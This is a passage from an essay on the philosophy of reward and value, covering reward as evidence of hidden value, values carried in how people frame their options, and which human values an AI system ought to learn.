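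The regress objection can therefore be answered, but only if innate reward still plays some role. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, treats inborn mechanisms and learned setpoints as complementary, which seems more plausible than either one alone.

If the cruel man's goal is to be decent, his choice of pill makes sense. The anti-thrill pill would remove an obstacle to his goal, while the anti-guilt pill would remove a warning that he was failing. The thrill is harder to explain, since it rewards him for moving away from his goal. Defenders of the goal-based view could attribute the thrill to another goal, such as status. But then he has a goal that he rejects, so having something as a goal isn't enough to make it what he really values.

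### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own solution is that the innate signal updates the mind, but the mind aims at something else, which he calls *basic value*. The mind never observes basic value directly, and reward is evidence about it. He compares this to seeing how far away an object is. Light on the retina changes the brain's estimate of the distance, but the estimate is about the object, not the light.

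AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed much the same idea in 2024 in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. They note that people often say they thought they wanted something, tried it, and found they didn't. This sounds like a mistaken belief about one's own values, and people can correct beliefs with evidence.

Their example is a diner who tries escamoles and enjoys them, so he concludes that they are good. Then he learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and thinks less of them. When someone tells him that they are healthy, he thinks better of them again, without any new reward. He then realizes that he would feel disgusted by any insect in his mouth, whether or not eating it conflicted with his values. His disgust is therefore weak evidence about his values, and he partly discounts it. This is called *explaining away*. For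 example, wet grass is evidence of rain, but much weaker evidence if the sprinkler was on.

De Font-Reaulx builds this idea into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. In the usual model, the learner estimates its future reward, r. In his, a hidden quantity θ (theta) determines how good each outcome is, and the learner has beliefs about what θ might be. Each reward signal changes those beliefs by Bayes' rule:

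new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(signal | what happened, θ)

V(s) = the average of V_θ(s), weighted by the learner's belief in each θ

Here V_θ(s) is what the situation would be worth if θ were correct, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The usual model is a special case in which the signal always equals the outcome's basic value.

Suppose the cruel man at first thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that mocking people has basic value. He thinks a thrill is 90 per cent likely if it does and 30 per cent likely if it doesn't. After two thrills, he learns that people have an inborn pleasure in an enemy's suffering, and decides that he would probably have felt the thrills whether or not mocking has basic value.

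| Stage | Chance of a thrill if mockery has value | Chance of a thrill if it doesn't | His belief that it has value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.9 | 0.3 | 10% |
| After one thrill | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| After two thrills | 0.9 | 0.3 | 50% |
| After learning where they come from | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |

The last step takes him back to where he started, because a thrill he would have felt anyway is no evidence. An ordinary value estimate would stay high until he had some disappointing experiences. The anti-thrill pill is now an obvious choice because it removes a misleading signal.

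The same reasoning applies to wireheading. A button wired to the reward signal triggers the signal whether or not pressing the button is worthwhile. Someone who knows this therefore has no reason to treat the signal as evidence that pressing is good, just as someone who recognises an optical illusion can disregard it. The rats that pressed levers for brain stimulation had no way of knowing that a researcher was producing the signal.

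One objection is that smokers know where their cravings come from and still have them. De Font-Reaulx's comparison with illusions suggests a reply. Two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are the same length. But that person would measure a plank before cutting it, whereas many smokers do light the cigarette. Knowing that a reward is misleading evidently doesn't always stop it from influencing what people do.

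De Font-Reaulx argues that every motivation is an estimate of basic value, so nothing has purely instrumental or purely terminal value. On this view, loving a friend is closer to judging that she matters than to using her as a means to basic value.

The weakest part of the theory is basic value. The man returned to 10 per cent only because he started there. If he had started at 60 per cent, the same reasoning would have returned him to 60, and he might have gone on mocking people without guilt. Ordinary temporal-difference learning wouldn't correct this either. De Font-Reaulx notes that it can find the right values if the signal is right on average, but not if the signal is consistently misleading. For example, if basic value were healthy eating and the signal responded to sugar, the learner would end up valuing sugar.

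To call a signal misleading, one needs to know the right answer. A tape measure can show that someone has misjudged a distance, but nobody knows how to check whether the thrill of cruelty is misleading. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that motivates people more the larger it is. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. Kurt's psychology makes sense even if nothing is holy, and de Font-Reaulx treats whether anything makes Kurt's estimates accurate as a further question. But if nothing does, it is hard to see how reward could be evidence of anything.

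Wentworth and Lorell have a somewhat better answer, because they take a person's values to be a structure in that person's own mind, separate from pleasure, choices and stated preferences. On this view, the man would be right about cruelty if that structure opposes it. But researchers would have to find such a structure and show that reward reveals it instead of creating it.

An experiment could at least test whether people treat reward as evidence. Researchers could give two groups a new drink containing a drug that makes them cheerful, and tell only one group about the drug. If reward is evidence, the informed group should like the drink itself less. They should also believe that every future glass will contain the drug, because otherwise even someone who only wanted reward would discount the drink. (Some people might value cheerfulness however it comes about, so the researchers would have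 to ask about that separately.)

### Values in the questions people ask

Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that some of a person's values lie in how she divides up her options before she evaluates any of them. Someone planning dinner might ask "spicy or mild?" or "meat or dairy?", and the two questions can lead to different meals even if her tastes and the food in the fridge are the same. Reinforcement learning researchers call this way of dividing up situations and actions the *state space*.

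Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself which of the two to have. Aronowitz thinks Masha still partly values the life she left.

One could object that the question is only a leftover from her old values. Aronowitz accepts something like this for certain artificial agents. If a designer builds one robot to get through hedge mazes and another to trim the hedges, only the trimmer needs to represent the height of the hedges. The designer can work out from each robot's goal what it should represent, so the representation adds nothing to the robot's values.

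Language and personal history also influence how people divide up events and options. In a 2018 study, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which matches how French uses verbs of motion. Such divisions can't be worked out from a person's present rewards, and they can affect what that person achieves. Aronowitz imagines Hamza, who wants to protect birds but compares single-pane with double-pane windows, although he knows that the coating matters more. He chooses the best option for birds, but his comparison is mostly based on differences that don't matter to them.

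The study of French and German speakers supports only part of this argument. It shows that divisions don't simply follow from present rewards, but it isn't evidence that French speakers value changes of direction. The claim about Masha requires evidence that old values survive in the way people divide up their options. Aronowitz knows of no study that has looked for this, and infers that old values survive this way from evidence that memories are often slow to update.

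Her theory also changes what people with conflicting values should do. Aronowitz thinks Masha could reasonably change either her habits or her beliefs, whereas on the usual view she should change her habits to fit her beliefs. Aronowitz also imagines Zaid, who spends so much time with his bird-loving brother that he starts planning around birds out of habit. She thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about birds, though she isn't sure others will agree.

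Suppose the cruel man takes the anti-thrill pill. He no longer enjoys humiliating people, but whenever he enters a meeting he still sorts his colleagues into those who would hit back and those who wouldn't. If Aronowitz is right, he is still partly attached to cruelty. That seems perceptive, but if Zaid's habit gives him a reason to care about birds, the man's habit would seem to give him a reason to go back to mocking people. Aronowitz can reply that such a reason needn't be decisive, and that it matters where a division came from. She would then need a way to tell good sources from bad ones that doesn't rely on the man's habits.

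### What should an AI that serves someone follow?

Some researchers want AI systems to learn what people value and then promote it. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, points out that people value things in several ways, so developers have to decide which the system should learn. He considers one candidate, a person's *reward function*, by which he means an inborn tendency to treat things such as food, company and injury as good or bad for the purpose of learning. This candidate has some appeal because it is more basic than a fondness for ice cream or a particular friend, which depends on a person's circumstances.

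Butlin proposes testing any such target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. A high-reward life might do fairly well on this test. It would contain plenty of food, good relationships (if only real ones bring much social reward) and little physical suffering. If progress in learning is also rewarding, as some researchers think, it would include knowledge and skill.

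It isn't clear that people have a single reward function. The brain seems to learn values through several systems, and each might use a different reward function. If reinforcement learning turns out to be a poor model of human choice, people may not have one at all. It is also unclear where the person ends and the environment begins. The brain produces its own reward signals, so if the "agent" is only the part that receives them, electrical stimulation could give it a very high-reward life that few people would call good.

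Suppose an AI system arranges the seating at the cruel man's meetings. If it followed his innate reward, or values it inferred from years of his behaviour, it might put him next to the colleague who stammers. If it followed his reflective judgement, it would keep them apart, which is clearly better.

However, reflective judgement can also be wrong. A woman who grew up believing that dancing is sinful may love it and condemn herself for it. A system that followed her reflective judgement would help her stop dancing, although her enjoyment may be a better guide to what is good for her. Wentworth and Lorell note that people sometimes pursue something for years before deciding that they were following a social script rather than their own values.

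So the authority claim is only partly right. These cases count strongly against treating innate reward as the final authority, but they don't show that learned values should be the authority instead, because people can learn cruelty as well as kindness. Reflection has a better claim, mainly because when we reflect, we can consider both rewards and learned values and ask where they came from. Reflection is less trustworthy when we leave them out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes a related assumption, that preferences adequately represent human values.

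A system that can't be sure which of these to follow has a reason to be careful. De Font-Reaulx, commenting online as paul dfr, argues that an agent unsure whether its reward signal is accurate should hesitate to do anything irreversible. Such a system would be much quicker to change the man's seat than to give him a pill. De Font-Reaulx also observes that some of the things he cares about most, such as having a room to sleep in, produce very little feeling. A system that used excitement to measure what he values would neglect them.

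Google DeepMind (2020) argues more broadly that technical work alone can't settle which values an AI system should have. Butlin's test doesn't settle this either, because it covers only what is good for the person whose values the system learns. The colleague who stammers has an interest in not being mocked, whatever the man really values.
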